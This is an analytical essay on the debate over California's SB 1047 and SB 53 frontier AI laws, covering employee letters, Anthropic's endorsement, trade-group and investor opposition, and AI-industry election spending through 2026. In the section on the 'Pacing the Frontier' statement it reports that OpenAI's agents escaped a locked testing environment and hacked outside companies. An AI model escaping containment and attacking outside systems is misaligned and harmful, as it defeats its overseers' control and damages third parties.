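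Only five signatories who opposed the bill listed Meta, Google or OpenAI as their employer, compared with 37 supporters who worked at those companies. Three of the five were at Meta, where three people also signed in support, one was at Google and one was at OpenAI. These counts do not show how opinion was divided inside the companies, because an engineer who agrees with the company's lobbying has little reason to sign anything when its lobbyists are already making the case.

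Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the two groups answering different questions. A researcher at OpenAI can say whether OpenAI is able to test its models, but many opponents were worried about whether anyone would keep releasing models for them to build on. One founder wrote that his healthcare company could not do its work without open-source AI, and a scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia feared that the bill would make it too risky for large companies to publish their models. Both could be wrong about the bill, but the employees' assurance about testing did not address their concerns.

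The opponents' letter did not mention China, though a few signatories did in comments below it. Rahul Sood, president of Irreverent Labs, asked, "Who would you rather win, China or America?" Gary Bradski, who runs the Open Source Vision Foundation, wrote that "China wants to eat our lunch". Ron Williams, the founder of Kindo, stated the asymmetry premise, claiming that the bill would help foreign powers it did not regulate. He offered no evidence, and none of the three worked for a frontier developer.

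Jeffrey Quesnelle wrote in his comment that his company, Nous Research, had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill, and that moving to another state was much easier than moving to another country. As with Google's warning, the loss would fall on California rather than the United States.

On the day Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) were still citing the employees' support. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they counted more than 120 staff of frontier companies among the bill's supporters and offered journalists interviews with three former OpenAI employees.

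### What employees can and cannot know

An engineer who tests models for dangerous capabilities knows how long the tests take, whether they have ever delayed a launch, and perhaps whether colleagues skip them under pressure. Legislators considering SB 1047 lacked this information. It covers only part of the bill's cost to a company, since lawyers and executives are more likely to know what the company spends on legal review or how it judges its liability.

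None of the employees who supported the bill published even the part of the compliance costs they could see. The confidentiality agreements that the June signatories complained about may be one reason. SB 1047 would have done little to fix this, because its whistleblower rules were designed to protect people who reported dangers or violations, not employees who told the state that compliance was cheaper than the company claimed.

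Working for an American developer helps much less in judging Chinese competition. An OpenAI researcher can download and test a Chinese open-source model, but so can a professor, and Stoica's public ranking was already measuring such models. The researcher cannot see a Chinese rival's schedule or budget, and has no special insight into whether California could enforce its law against that rival.

The race objection needs all four of its premises, so good evidence on cost alone could have defeated it. The employees gave Newsom their informed opinion that the burden was manageable. This had some value, particularly because they were contradicting their employers, but he could not convert it into an estimate in weeks or dollars.

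### "Pacing the Frontier"

By 2026 employees were organising on a much larger scale, over matters that states do not control. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand people had urged the two companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI use. On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about the speed of AI development.

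The employees' statement appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A copy of the list saved that day had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported over 1,200 a day later, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 at the start of August.

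The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Automated AI development here means AI systems doing AI research, which the companies believed might be close. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not ask the states to do anything.

They were still a minority. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post that reproduced the statement, included a rough count based on LinkedIn headcounts:

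| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

Senior people were more willing to sign than these shares suggest. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and both companies backed the statement. The increase in OpenAI signatories, from 15 in September 2024 to 350, is a poor measure of growing dissent because the later signatories were not opposing their employer.

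The signatories acknowledged a problem close to the one behind the race objection. They wrote that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to go first. Opponents of state laws conclude from this pressure that America should not burden its own developers, while the signatories concluded that governments should make it possible for rivals to slow down together.

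Several of them were blunter in comments that thezvi collected, treating the race as the reason to act. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that since nobody would stop alone, "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll feared an international race to the bottom that no nation would win.

The sentence about competitive pressure concerns deliberately slowing development, which SB 53 does not require, though an opponent of the law could still quote it. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wanted to begin with "stronger domestic transparency" about how companies train and use their most advanced systems, but warned that transparency alone "won't solve an international race". SB 53 already requires some disclosure of that kind, though Wolfe did not mention the law.

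In September 2026, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws made a related request to the companies. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced that the legislators wanted developers to negotiate a joint pacing agreement immediately, with outside verification, and that the agreement would not replace state action.

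## Why did Anthropic endorse SB 53, and where did other developers stand?

On 8 September 2025 Anthropic became the first large AI developer to endorse SB 53. It argued that the bill would turn the leading companies' existing safety practices into legal duties, and that those practices had not stopped them from competing hard. OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI did not join the endorsement, but none of them appeared on the Assembly committee's list of opponents three days later, which consisted of nine business associations.

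### Anthropic's case for the bill

In 2024 Anthropic hedged its approval of SB 1047, writing "we are not certain of this", but Anthropic (2025) encouraged California to pass SB 53 without a similar hedge. The company still thought frontier safety was "best addressed at the federal level", but it did not expect Congress to act soon enough, writing that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Amodei had given Newsom much the same reason a year earlier. In a later policy framework, Anthropic said Congress should override state laws only if it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the company's own proposals on catastrophic risk.

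Anthropic mainly argued that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. The company already published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and "system cards" that describe each model's capabilities and limitations. It wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches "while vigorously competing at the frontier".

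Anthropic argued that a law was still needed because companies already doing all this might stop. As models became more powerful, it wrote, developers could face "growing incentives" to cut back on safety work and disclosure to keep up with rivals. A law would remove those incentives by making disclosure compulsory for every large developer.

Anthropic also preferred the design of SB 53 to the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." Amodei told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because the field was moving so fast that precise tests would soon be out of date.

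Anthropic wanted the law strengthened in three ways. It called the computing threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. It thought developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed, whereas SB 53 only lets California's Department of Technology recommend new definitions to the legislature each year.

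More detailed disclosure would mean more work for Anthropic, so its request suggests that it did not fear SB 53 would slow it down. A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture, as it has been accused of doing. But none of its three requests would have restored the independent audits that the bill had lost a few days earlier.

Anthropic's letter to the Assembly repeats most of the public statement almost word for word. However, the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed lacks the three requests and the statement's closing reference to "maintaining America's AI leadership". Legislators who relied on the committee's analysis read that Anthropic could accept the bill, but they read nothing from the company about competition with other countries.

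### How much of the race objection it answered

By endorsing SB 53, Anthropic most directly disputed the cost premise, since requiring the main developers to do what they already do should add little cost. It also disputed the balance premise by predicting that the transparency rules would have "an important impact on frontier AI safety".

To support the point about cost, Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had done this kind of testing "while being a profitable and fast-growing company", and he reasoned that other large developers could manage it too. This is better evidence than Imbue's statement in 2024, since SB 53 would cover Anthropic. But it doesn't show whether the testing slowed Anthropic down. A company can grow quickly and still release its models a month later than it otherwise would have, and Amodei gave no figure for the staff or time the work took.

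Anthropic did not challenge the goal of staying ahead of China. A legislator who wanted American companies to win the race could still vote for SB 53 on Anthropic's reasoning, and would only have to accept that publishing safety documents does not endanger the American lead.

Anthropic's argument for a legal minimum relies on the same reasoning as the race objection. If an American company that discloses more than its rivals risks falling behind them, a country whose companies must disclose more than foreign ones may run the same risk. Anthropic's remedy was "a level playing field", but California can enforce one between OpenAI and Anthropic much more easily than between either of them and a developer in China. Anthropic did not mention this weakness, or respond to it by pointing out that SB 53 applies to developers of any nationality.

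The claim that the law imposes little burden is also in some tension with the claim that companies will be tempted to abandon the practices it requires, since they would gain no advantage by dropping practices that don't burden them. Both could be true because Anthropic describes the incentives as "growing", so disclosure may be easy now and harder later, when tests take longer or produce more alarming results. In that case, the companies' experience in 2025 is only a partial guide to how much the law will burden them in 2030.

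### Did the practices already exist?

Several people outside Anthropic also thought SB 53 largely wrote existing practice into law. Encode AI, a co-sponsor, said in a press release that the bill "codifies voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in Transformer, reported that most affected companies already shared their safety policies and model reports, "albeit inconsistently".

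*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the fullest count of companies with published safety policies. It lists twelve, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. The count dates from December, after Newsom had signed SB 53, so a company could in principle have published its policy because the law was coming. Voluntary promises also had limits. Twenty companies had agreed to publish such policies, sixteen of them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and eight had not done so a year and a half later.

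The next table compares the duties in SB 53, as the Assembly committee summarised them, with what the large developers were doing in 2025.

| Duty | Practice in 2025 | What SB 53 added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Most large developers had one | Ten topics to cover, a yearly review, published reasons within 30 days of a material change, fines for breaking the framework |
| Publish a report with each new model | Common but inconsistent | A deadline (no later than the release), the results of risk assessments, and how far outside evaluators were involved |
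| Report serious incidents to the state | Not among the practices Anthropic cited | 15 days, or 24 hours where lives are in imminent danger |
| Assess risks from the developer's own internal use of its models | Not among the practices Anthropic cited | A confidential summary to the state, normally every three months |
| Give safety staff an anonymous channel for concerns | Not among the practices Anthropic cited | Monthly updates to the employee on the company's investigation |

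Anthropic's claim is well supported for the first two duties, which are the most visible. The committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose, and a developer can meet the reporting duty with the system card it would have published anyway. A company that already writes both documents carefully should have only modest extra work.

Anthropic's claim that "these requirements" would formalise existing practices is too broad. It had just listed incident reports, confidential quarterly summaries on internal use, whistleblower protections and fines, but its examples of existing practices covered only frameworks and system cards. The summaries in particular look like new work, and the trade groups that wrote to the committee singled them out as "unnecessary".

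Most frontier developers except Meta had signed the EU's Code of Practice, according to Transformer, but European rules did not cover everything in California's law. Politico reported two gaps between that law and the EU's AI Act, in an article that the blogger meetrajeshwar reposted as *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*. California makes companies' safety plans public, while the EU has companies send them to governments privately. Unlike the EU, California also requires reports of crimes that a model commits without human oversight and of a model deceiving its developer.

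SB 53's most important change was probably to make developers' safety promises binding. A developer that ignores its own safety framework now risks a fine as well as embarrassment. That could delay releases at companies that were not keeping their promises, though outsiders cannot easily tell which companies those are.

### Compliance since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic had published its compliance plan on 19 December 2025, the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control of a model, and the company's response to an incident. In the accompanying post, Anthropic praised the law for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures".

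Anthropic called this document its Frontier Compliance Framework and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. The website TensorFeed reported that OpenAI made the same split in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Both companies evidently thought their existing policies were insufficient, or that submitting them would be imprudent. This is slight evidence against the claim that SB 53 only formalised existing practice, because the companies had to write and review a second document and must now maintain it. Still, it is hard to see how this extra work could make an American developer lose its lead over China.

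By July 2026 the documents had improved, though not as much as supporters might have hoped. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and had registered support for SB 53, so it had no obvious reason to play down the law's effects.

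Weak frameworks suggest that SB 53 imposes a light burden, because a developer is unlikely to lose months to commitments it hasn't made. The institute linked the new frameworks to deadlines in both the United States and the EU, so nobody can attribute all of this work to California. If a company had to do most of it for the EU anyway, SB 53 added even less of a burden.

The new documents contain very little information about the staff hours, legal fees or launch delays that compliance involves. Official reports won't help much either, because although California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general must publish yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports from January 2027, neither has to ask about these burdens.

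When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that companies might weaken their safety programmes to compete. Its conduct in 2026 supports that warning more than it supports the law as a remedy. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse course.

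SB 53 did not prevent this change. The law does not dictate what a developer promises, and Anthropic had kept the Responsible Scaling Policy outside its compliance framework. In December, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025) quoted Anthropic as writing that under SB 53, transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". That is true of the documents the law covers, but a developer can still openly abandon a safety commitment.

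The burden may also be low because more demanding bills tend not to survive. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS covering the period to June 2026, found that the most ambitious state proposals had failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". SB 53 is therefore good evidence against the race objection to similar laws, but much weaker evidence about bills that include audits or a power to block releases.

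### Were OpenAI and Meta opponents?

Press accounts of Meta's and OpenAI's positions on SB 53 contradict one another. Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* described the companies as "among the largest and most vocal opponents of the bill". Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*, citing Politico, reported that neither had publicly opposed it.

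The documents fit Politico's account better. Neither company is on the Assembly committee's list of opponents. OpenAI's August 2025 letter criticized state rules but did not name SB 53, and OpenAI offered in it to consider being the first to sign up to a "California Approach". Industry Insider cited that letter and reports of technology money going to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It cited no statement by Meta about the bill. It also wrote that SB 53 applied to companies that had invested more than $100 million in a model, which was the threshold in SB 1047, Wiener's 2024 bill. The reporter may also have carried over the companies' positions from 2024, when both opposed that bill by name.

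"Did not publicly oppose" does not rule out private opposition, though. The same Politico article called the signing the end of "a lobbying battle with big tech companies" such as OpenAI and Meta. Transformer reported that technology companies were pushing back mostly in Wiener's office, where they complained about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. It did not list competition with China among their complaints. If that list is complete, the race objection appeared in OpenAI's letter to the governor but not in the detailed bargaining over the bill.

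Outsiders cannot trace most of that bargaining. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm whistleblowers could do them by revealing proprietary information, but he did not say which companies. When the newspaper requested the legislature's records, it received letters to committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. Wiener's office would not say who had asked for the late changes.

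Anthropic also worked in private before endorsing SB 53. It hired a Sacramento lobbying firm, Niemela Pappas & Associates. Wiener's spokesman told the Public Press that the company had also given "technical assistance" on the bill, so the bill it endorsed partly reflected its own advice.

After Newsom signed the law, both supposed opponents praised it. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that Meta called it "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. OpenAI told news outlets it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", though Fortune noted that OpenAI attached a condition about how the state implemented the law. OpenAI was presumably referring to the provision that lets the state accept federal incident-reporting rules, which is the part of SB 53 closest to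 what the company had requested in August.

Some coverage read too much into these statements. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* wrote that "other AI developers got behind Wiener's effort", citing Meta as its example. But Meta's spokesman was commenting after Newsom had signed the law, too late to help it pass. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, was more accurate in describing "soft support" and adding that both companies still warned about a patchwork of state laws.

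These statements make it harder to cite OpenAI or Meta in support of the race objection, because a company that expected SB 53 to give China the lead is unlikely to have called it a positive step. The companies may have praised the law to be polite to a governor who will decide on other bills, but in that case the earlier warnings may have been tactical too.

### Google, Microsoft and xAI

Neither Google nor Microsoft registered a position on SB 53 with the committee. Google had warned against state AI legislation in general, as had Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025). Microsoft had been officially neutral on SB 1047.

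Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) recorded "No public stance" for xAI. Musk had backed the much stricter SB 1047 a year earlier, so his company's silence was a loss for Wiener. It also left Anthropic as the only frontier developer endorsing SB 53.

Brookings estimated that five to eight companies would fall under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also claimed that no existing model had reached the computing threshold, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. Of the six developers in this comparison, one supported the bill and none formally opposed it.

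### The associations that did oppose it

The committee's analysis of 11 September listed nine opponents:

| Position | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Opposed | Business Software Association, Chamber of Progress, Consumer Technology Association, Los Angeles County Business Federation, Silicon Valley Leadership Group |
| Opposed unless amended | California Chamber of Commerce, Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), Insights Association, TechNet |

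The second group would have dropped its opposition if the legislature had made the changes it wanted. Committee staff warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions after the previous week's amendments. At least four of the nine (the Consumer Technology Association, the Chamber of Progress, CalChamber and TechNet) had also asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.

A company can benefit from a trade association's opposition to a bill without opposing it publicly. The association signs the letter, and its members' names do not appear on the committee's list. A member that dislikes the bill can let the letter stand, keep negotiating with the senator, and congratulate the governor if he signs. Lima-Strong reported that CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, which count some of the large developers as members, urged Newsom to veto SB 53. The Future of Life Institute found that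 Meta had opposed New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill, through affiliated groups including CCIA.

A legislator cannot infer a company's position from its trade association's letter. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all belonged to TechNet in 2024. If Anthropic was still a member in September 2025, it supported SB 53 while TechNet opposed the bill. The letter also doesn't show whether OpenAI or Google asked for it, merely tolerated it or disagreed with parts of it.

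The joint letter from CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet is more specific about the burden than anything OpenAI wrote. The groups objected to a fine of up to $1 million for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also wanted more flexibility in the 15-day deadline for incident reports, because a company might not know all the facts by then. These complaints concern particular clauses, and a legislature could fix most of them without abandoning the bill. The groups didn't estimate the total cost or any delay.

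In the passages the committee printed, the groups mentioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek only to argue that the bill covered too few companies. They did not claim that SB 53 would help China overtake the United States. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group also focused on California when it reacted to the signing. Its chief executive, Ahmad Thomas, told KQED that the state had to strengthen its role as "the global leader in AI" and avoid "undue burdens" on innovative companies.

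On the day SB 53 was signed, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that critics still thought state laws could slow innovation while the United States was racing China. But no frontier developer had made that case against SB 53 to the committee by name, and the only one that had registered a position had asked legislators to pass the bill.

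## How far were investors divided?

The best-known investors in the debate over SB 1047 opposed the bill, as did the national association of venture capital firms. The clearest dissent came later from Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic, who spent $3.3 million in 2026 supporting Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's frontier AI law. By then the industry's disagreement had moved into congressional elections, where groups tied to Anthropic and to OpenAI's backers were spending tens of millions of dollars. Their ads largely avoided mentioning AI, including the race objection.

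### Andreessen Horowitz on China

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the fullest case of any investor in a letter to Wiener on 2 August 2024. The firm wrote that its funds' investments in nearly 100 AI developers gave it "keen insight" into the technology. According to Transformer, both the firm and the startup accelerator Y Combinator owned part of OpenAI.

The firm brought up China twice. Near the start, it cited a New York Times article from the week before, warned that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the best American models, and concluded that this was "the worst time" to put new burdens on the field. Any delay does matter more when the lead is narrow, but the firm did not estimate how much SB 1047 would slow anyone, and, as with Stoica's forecast, the lead was shrinking without any California law.

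Later in the letter, it warned that California could lose developers to other states and countries, "including China". Its examples were Apple, HP and Tesla, which had moved their headquarters or built large sites in other US states, such as North Carolina and Texas, rather than abroad.

The firm's legal argument weakens the point further. The firm complained that the bill required no connection between a developer and California, and argued that a state's power ends at its border, so developers could avoid the bill by moving out of state. If that was right, a Chinese developer would escape the law, as the race objection assumes. But an American developer could also escape it by moving to Texas, and the country would lose little except the cost of the move.

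The firm made its case more bluntly to voters. On its campaign website, stopsb1047.com, it claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", Transformer reported, and it supplied a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. The firm's chief legal officer, who signed the letter to Wiener, predicted only that the bill would weaken America's position.

### Would the bills have covered startups?

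Most of the firm's letter concerns startups, and that part is easier to check because both California bills set size thresholds.

Andreessen Horowitz wrote that even early-stage startups' training costs "routinely exceed" SB 1047's threshold of $100 million. As evidence, it pointed to startups, including several it had backed, that had raised well over $100 million. But a company that raises $100 million may not spend it all on training, and the threshold applied to each model separately.

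The firm also counted the models above the bill's lower computing threshold, which applied to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, often for a particular purpose). It found at least three, none from a small company: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4.

It then predicted that the thresholds would soon cover many startups, because developers were using about four times as much computing power each year and because of Moore's law, the observation that chips keep improving at little extra cost. For models trained from scratch, this prediction did not account for the bill's cost test. If computing becomes cheaper, a startup can cross the computing threshold for less than $100 million and remain exempt.

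The firm had a better argument about companies that adapt other people's models. The version of the bill it read could cover a startup for fine-tuning a large model, however little the startup spent. Before the final votes, the legislature fixed much of this by no longer treating a company as a developer for fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million.

Y Combinator organised a letter in which startups warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", which Wiener called "categorically false", according to Transformer. Andreessen Horowitz described the criminal penalty more carefully, explaining that developers would have to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury. The firm accepted that perjury requires wilful conduct, but feared that executives would be prosecuted over judgement calls about uncertain dangers. The criminal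 penalty had been removed by the time the bill reached Newsom.

Investors had less to say about SB 53's direct effect on startups, since its revenue threshold spares them the heavier duties. Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, told Reuters in a remark reprinted by Industry Insider that the bill's "biggest danger" was the precedent it set for other states. He expected 50 sets of rules that startups could not afford to navigate. This is the patchwork objection, which applies to small companies only if other states omit California's revenue threshold or set a much lower one. McCune did not mention China in that remark.

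The claim that SB 1047 would hurt startups also fits poorly with the claim that it would help China. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the bill would handicap entrepreneurs and open-source projects "to the benefit of big tech". But the largest American developers are closest to the frontier that Chinese companies are trying to reach, so it is hard to see how a law that benefited them would help China catch up. Those developers did not seem to expect a benefit, since Transformer found that no large technology company had publicly supported the bill. Both claims could still be true if the law burdened every developer but burdened startups most.

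As Ion Stoica had argued, open-source models could connect the two claims if American developers stopped publishing their models and small companies switched to Chinese ones. Andreessen Horowitz defended open source at length in its letter, but its main arguments were that published models are easier to inspect and increase competition.

### The venture capital association

The National Venture Capital Association, which represents hundreds of firms, asked Newsom for a veto on 12 September 2024. NVCA (2024) warned that high compliance costs and liability would push innovation "outside of California and our nation", though it did not name China. It also argued that the bill would hinder companies developing AI that could protect Californians against "dangerous models developed elsewhere".

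That last argument, that a slowdown is itself a safety risk, goes beyond the usual complaint about competitiveness. It would be serious if SB 1047 had substantially delayed defensive tools. But the association did not name any such tool, estimate the delay, or discuss which companies the bill's thresholds would exempt.

### Investors on the other side

The best-documented dissenter among investors was Larsen, a crypto billionaire. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that he had pledged $3.5 million to help Bores, and identified him as an investor in Anthropic, the company that supported regulation. One donor to one candidate is weak evidence of a division among investors, and Larsen's stake in Anthropic makes it weaker. The investors who opposed regulation had a comparable interest, since Andreessen Horowitz and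 Y Combinator both owned part of OpenAI.

However, Anthropic's investors did not necessarily share its politics. Amazon and Google have both invested heavily in Anthropic, but in 2024 Transformer listed them among the companies that were lobbying against SB 1047 or belonged to groups that were. Some of those groups, including TechNet, later opposed SB 53 too. This is weak evidence of investor opinion, because companies don't always share the views of their trade groups and Google also trains its own frontier models.

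### Two political networks

In August 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 53, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants Congress to set the rules for AI. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, responded with Public First Action, a nonprofit with associated super PACs.

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
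|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Anthropic |
| Money raised, by its own account | $125 million in the second half of 2025 | Over $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
| View of state AI laws | Congress should set one national framework | States should keep their laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards |

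Election filings support a lower figure for Leading the Future. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the group's main committee reported raising $50.3 million directly in 2025. The Brockmans gave $25 million, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. Ron Conway, the Newsom ally whom Astral Codex Ten had blamed for the veto of SB 1047, also donated.

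OpenAI and Anthropic both stressed that they were independent of these groups, though the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported that OpenAI's global policy chief had helped conceive Leading the Future. Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025) noted that Meta had its own super PAC, partly to counter state regulation. Meta had called SB 53 "a positive step" only a few months earlier.

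Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 but barred the group from using it to influence federal elections. News outlets had reported that the money would help elect candidates who favoured AI safeguards. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction, which Anthropic disclosed only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors. In July Anthropic gave another $20 million and announced that neither donation could be used in any federal, state or local election (Anthropic, 2026).

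The donations may still have helped indirectly. A nonprofit like Public First Action generally has to keep political activity below half of its spending, so Anthropic's $40 million for public education could allow it to spend more of other donors' money on elections. Many of those donors are anonymous. Dario Amodei is an exception. He personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours regulation, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

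### How far did the ads invoke China?

Only one of Leading the Future's first two candidate ads, released in December 2025, mentioned China. That ad backed Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas. It praised his support for "American technology investment right here in Texas, so we can defeat China", as Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* reported. The ad mentioned neither AI nor any state law, so it did not make the "China race" objection to state AI laws.

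The other ad attacked Bores, whose RAISE Act was the natural target for the "China race" objection. Leading the Future instead claimed that his bill would "crush innovation", "cost New York jobs" and "fail to keep people safe". Its later ads cited his links to unpopular billionaires and to Palantir, the data company where he had worked. The group may have judged that Democratic voters in Manhattan cared more about Palantir than about China.

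Leading the Future did mention China when it addressed a national audience. After the primary, its co-leader Josh Vlasto said the group wanted a federal framework that "ensures America wins the race against China", along with good jobs and protections for children.

Anthropic also used the race to justify its donations. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that good policy would "keep America ahead in the AI race", partly through export controls on advanced chips. In July it added that the government should stop foreign rivals from copying American models. These measures would slow China down, whereas opponents of state laws wanted to avoid slowing America down. Effective export controls could offset a small delay from a transparency law, but Anthropic did not estimate either effect.

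Most ads from both networks did not mention AI. The Los Angeles Times described one that quoted Donald Trump's praise of Celeste Maloy, a Republican in Utah, and another that credited Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, with "standing up to big pharma". Voters who saw these ads would not have learned that the AI industry was divided or that it was paying for them.

### The campaign over Alex Bores

The networks mostly avoided each other's races, but both spent heavily on the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Bores, who ran in that primary, was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed by then. These are the main AI-linked groups and their spending, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

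| Group | Position | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | Over $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network | For Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to AI safety groups | For Bores | $2.5 million |

Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026, by about 35% to 39% with most of the votes counted. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its money was only one of several possible reasons. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, endorsed Lasher, his protégé, as did Governor Kathy Hochul. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million on Lasher's behalf, more than Leading the Future spent.

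The attacks may even have helped Bores. Weigel (2025) writes in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was not close to the lead when they began and that they made him nationally known. On the prediction market Kalshi, his chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November to 31% on the day before the vote. Lasher's chance also rose, from 61% to 68%, so the attacks and the publicity did not simply move support from one man to the other.

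The industry did not gain a clear ally either. Lasher had promised during the campaign to support a national moratorium on building data centers, and in his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. He treated the rival networks as one industry trying to influence an election, and their disagreement did not lead him, at least, to trust the side friendlier to regulation.

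### What happened in November

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries but about $8.5 million in the run-up to the general election, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026). HR NEWS reported that only 5% of their direct spending went to competitive general-election races.

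Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats, so its long list of winners is weak evidence of its influence. Its riskier choices did badly. Committees in or close to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost. The Republican House candidates Leading the Future supported in Montana and North Carolina also lost. One Democrat it backed, Jared Moskowitz of Florida, kept a contested seat.

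Public First also had mixed results. It supported several Republicans who lost and had more success with Democrats, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. It gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who was leading in his race when the first results came in. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel won a House seat after making his support for state AI laws in the legislature central to his campaign. Candidates who sponsored AI regulation could evidently still win, even in a year when the industry spent heavily on elections.

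Some Republicans concluded that the appeal to China had failed. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, said in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". She was talking about her party's general message on AI. Voters also heard complaints about data centers, and Democrats were winning across the country that night. The election results therefore do not show what voters thought of the argument that a particular state law would help China.

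### A warning or a sign of division?

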